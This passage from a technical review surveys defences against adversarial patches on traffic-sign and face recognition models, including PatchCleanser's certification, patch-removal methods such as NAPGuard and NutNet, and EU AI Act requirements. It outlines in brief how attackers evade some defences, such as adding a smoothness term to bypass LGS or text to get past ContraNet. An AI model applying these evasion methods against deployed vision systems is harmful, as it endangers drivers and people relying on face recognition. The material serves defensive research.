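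In this example, the masks are numbered 1 to 9 from the top left, and a patch at the top right, under mask 3, makes a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph sign. In the first round, the classifier labels nine copies of the image, each with one mask. If all nine labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, for each mask whose label differs from the majority, it keeps that mask on the image and adds each of the nine masks in turn. It returns the minority label only if all nine second-round labels match it.

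| First mask | First-round answer | Answers after adding a second mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stop | Stop, all nine times | Accepted |
| 7 | Yield | Stop with mask 3, yield with the others | Discarded |
| The other seven | 45 mph | Not needed, because this is the majority | Overruled |

The guarantee requires the classifier to read the clean image correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks. With nine masks, that makes 9 + 36 = 45 versions. If it passes, any version of the patched image in which a mask hides the patch will also get the correct answer, because it is identical to a masked clean image. PatchCleanser can return an answer in three ways, and none of them can produce an error:

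1. All the first-round answers agree. One of them comes from the mask that hides the patch and is correct, so they all are.
2. A minority answer passes the second round. One of the second masks hides the patch and gives the correct answer, so an incorrect minority answer could not have passed.
3. No minority answer passes, and PatchCleanser returns the majority answer. If the majority were wrong, the correct answer from the mask that hides the patch would have been in the minority and would have passed the second round.

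The argument holds for any patch pattern, so it covers even an attacker who knows every detail of the defence, provided the patch is no larger than the defender assumed.

Checking the condition requires a clean image and its true label. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of test images that meet it, and it does not guarantee a correct answer for a new photo from the road. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images after deployment, including those that already carry a patch.

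### Certified accuracy and its cost

PatchCleanser, using 36 masks and a transformer classifier, certified 62.1% of ImageNet photos against a square patch covering 2% of the image. The best earlier method, PatchGuard, had certified 26.0%. PatchCleanser's accuracy on clean photos was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below that of the undefended classifier. Its certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the image and 20.5% for one covering a quarter of it.

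An attacker who can choose the patch's shape or use several patches is harder to stop. In a test on 500 photos, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for a square covering 1% of the image to 49.8% for any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2% for one square covering 2% of the image and 45.8% for two squares covering 1% each. The two-patch result is relevant to stop signs because attackers often use several stickers.

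The defence is also slow, taking 672 milliseconds per image. A camera running at 30 frames a second records about 20 frames in that time. A faster setting with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of photos. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the defence on only some video frames, or on several processors at once.

Traffic signs were much harder to certify than ordinary photos. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, from November 2026, applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 cropped German signs, assuming a square patch that covers 2.4% of the image. The guarantee held for only 1.7% of signs with a small network and 4.8% with ResNet-50. Masks near the border caused errors on about 3% of signs, and masks over the centre on 50% to 59%. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same when the digits are hidden, and the small network certified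 none of the 651 speed limit signs.

Training the classifier on signs covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, with extra weight on masks near the centre, raised certified accuracy to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for ResNet-50. The guarantee still applies because the rules for masking and certification stayed the same. With the defence running, ResNet-50 classified 93.7% of clean signs correctly, compared with 99.2% for the ordinary network without a defence.

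The retrained ResNet-50 also classified 85.7% of signs correctly with actual patches on them. The researchers had computed those patches against the undefended classifier, so this was not an adaptive attack. An adaptive attack might lower accuracy further, but not below the certified 60.0% if it uses one square patch of the assumed size.

That size is small compared with earlier attacks. A 10-by-10-inch sticker, the smallest in the REAP benchmark, covers about 8% of a close crop around a 36-inch stop sign. A single mask could cover McAfee's two-inch strip of tape, but it would also cover much of the digit that the tape altered. Retraining can help only if some trace of the symbol remains visible.

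Other recent certified methods have had less testing on these tasks. *CertMask* (2025), a masking defence that competes with PatchCleanser, and *MRCert* each test on three general image collections. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models with Top-k* (2025) includes German traffic signs, but certifies only that the correct class stays among the model's k highest-ranked answers, which is a weaker guarantee for a car that has to act on one answer. None of the three papers includes tests on faces.

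### Why faces and detectors are harder to certify

PatchCleanser depends on the label staying the same when a mask covers part of the image. A face model returns an embedding instead of a label, and every mask changes that embedding's similarity to the enrolled one. The system could treat "match" and "no match" as two labels, but this creates a problem for genuine users.

Suppose a user scores 0.70 against her own record, the threshold is 0.4, and a mask over her eyes lowers the score to 0.30. That mask gives "no match", while the other masks give "match". In the second round, her eyes stay hidden, so every additional mask probably gives "no match" too. PatchCleanser then accepts the minority answer and rejects her, although no one has attacked the system. It might resist impersonation well but turn away legitimate users. For identification, each new enrolment also adds a possible answer,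 so an operator would have to check the guarantee again.

In their survey of physical attacks on face recognition, Wang and colleagues note that certified defences have seen little use in this field. They suggest that the reason may be the complexity of the models and the high dimensionality of face data.

Detectors are also difficult to defend because they return a varying number of boxes, and a hidden sign has no box and so no label to compare. A mask large enough to hide a nearby poster can also cover a distant sign completely.

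Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared two certified defences with nine uncertified ones for detecting people rather than signs. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds people and falls when it makes false detections. With one patch in the scene, YOLO v3 scored 32 without a defence, 69 with either certified method, DetectorGuard or ObjectSeeker, and 87 with the best uncertified one. The patch was not adapted to the defences, so the comparison favours the methods without a guarantee. ObjectSeeker also has to consider every possible patch location, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

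### Finding the patch and removing it

Most of the uncertified defences try to locate the patch and erase it before the detector processes the image. SAC uses a network that marks patch pixels. NAPGuard uses a second detector trained to put boxes around patches. NutNet uses a generative model trained on ordinary images, and removes regions that do not resemble them.

Zheng and colleagues tested these defences with 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors. Average precision was 31 without a defence, 61 with SAC, 76 with NAPGuard and 77 with NutNet. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. A defence can disrupt a patch without outlining it exactly, and the detector may still make errors even when the outline is accurate.

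These scores fall when the attacker adapts the attack to the defence. An older method, LGS, finds sharp changes between neighbouring pixels and smooths them out. The attacker can bypass it by adding a smoothness term to the loss, much like the total variation term in the eyeglass attack. SAC was also easy to bypass. PAD performed much better because it relies on a large segmentation model that the attacker could not easily optimise through, but it took about 30 seconds per image. It also tended to mistake people for patches in photos of printed patches.

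Defences are also weak against natural-looking patches. NAPGuard raised average precision by 43 points against one conventional patch but by only 3 and 8 points against two natural-looking ones. Part of this gap arises because the natural-looking patches did less damage. Without a defence, the detectors still scored 71 and 73 under these patches, compared with 37 under the conventional one. SAC, however, recovered almost nothing in either case.

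Zheng and colleagues trace the problem to the patches used in training. When they retrained three of the defences on their larger, more varied collection, average precision rose by about 15 points. The improvement did not reliably extend to new patch designs. Against one kind of patch absent from the new training set, SAC improved from 4 to 71, but another retrained defence improved only from 18 to 22.

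### DiffSign posters and the cost to real signs

Ma and colleagues tested the same three defences on their DiffSign posters and measured how often two of the defended systems still detected real signs.

| Defence | Posters still reported as signs | Real signs still detected |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
| SAC | 58% | Not reported |
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

NAPGuard kept almost all the real signs but may have stopped hardly any posters, since DiffSign had succeeded about as often against undefended detectors. NutNet stopped more posters but also removed most real signs, which left the detector nearly useless. A car using it would detect posters eleven times as often as real signs.

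NutNet had been the best defence in the tests on people, so its failure here probably comes from the task. A real traffic sign, like a patch, is a bold printed pattern in a small part of the scene. Ma and colleagues add that their posters look much like real signs, so such defences either remove both or keep both. SAC's 58% is hard to judge without knowing how many real signs it removed.

The researchers did not adapt their posters to these three defences, so an attacker who knew which defence a car used might do better. A car's memory for signs gives it some accidental protection against hiding attacks but does not help against these posters.

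Ma and colleagues also tested ContraNet, which checks whether a picture contradicts the label the model gives it. It can reject a picture of a ghost labelled "stop sign", for example. ContraNet detected the posters without text but missed those with text, even text that people might not be able to read. An attacker can therefore get past it by asking the image generator for text. Ma and colleagues still consider the approach promising, because a defence that required legible, correct text would force the attacker to make the poster look more like a real sign.

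Simple image filters were less useful. Compression, added noise and two kinds of blurring stopped some attacks at high strength, but others still succeeded. Reducing the number of colour levels did not help.

### Defences made for face recognition

Unlike a general image classifier, a face recognition system can use the expected positions of the eyes, nose and mouth and, in verification, a reference photo of the person. One method in the survey by Wang and colleagues compares small regions of the new photo with the same regions of the reference photo to find suspicious accessories. The method could expose patterned glasses, but it also has to tolerate new glasses, make-up and ageing.

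Another method, AmI, identifies the neurons in the face model that respond to features such as eyes and noses. It then makes a copy of the model that strengthens the outputs of these neurons and weakens those of the others. If the original and the copy identify a photo as different people, AmI treats the photo as an attack. This might fail against patches made with a face generator, such as GenAP's, because they contain realistic eyes and eyebrows.

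RADAP trains with irregular masks, both to help the face model recognise partly covered faces and to improve a separate network that finds the patch. Wang and colleagues describe how these three methods work but give no results for adaptive attacks on them.

DIFFender uses a diffusion model to add noise to a photo and then remove it, several times. Ordinary areas come out much the same each time, while the patch area varies, which reveals where the patch is. The model then fills that area with plausible content. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, this randomness made DIFFender harder to attack adaptively than NutNet. However, it was weaker than NutNet against ordinary patches on people, with an average precision of only 56. Face recognition carries a further risk, because a model that fills in the area around the eyes invents some of the features used to identify the person.

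A different approach is to look at the face again from another angle. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, train one network to recognise the face and another to move the camera. After each view, the first network updates a summary b of what the system has observed so far, and the second chooses the next movement. In theory, the best movement is the one whose view o gives the largest value of

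H(y | b) − H(y | b, o)

where H measures uncertainty about the identity y. If two identities are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the next view changes the odds to 90% and 10%, it falls to 0.47 bits, so that view is worth 0.53 bits. Over several views, evidence from the rest of the face can outweigh a patch that works well from only one angle.

The method lowered the average attack success rate by 95% across types of attack it had not been trained on. This result does not measure how well it resists an adaptive attacker, who would optimise the patch for the camera's likely movements. Face3DAdv already optimises glasses for many head positions, so such a patch could remain effective as the camera moves. A fixed office camera also can't move around a visitor. The system could ask visitors to turn their heads, but like presentation attack detection, this would add a step for every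 genuine user.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It does not specify a test, a patch size or a maximum attack success rate.

Under the Act, remote biometric identification is high-risk, but systems that only verify a person's claimed identity, such as a phone lock, are not. The article does not apply directly to sign recognition in ordinary cars, which the EU regulates through vehicle approval. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account in future vehicle rules.
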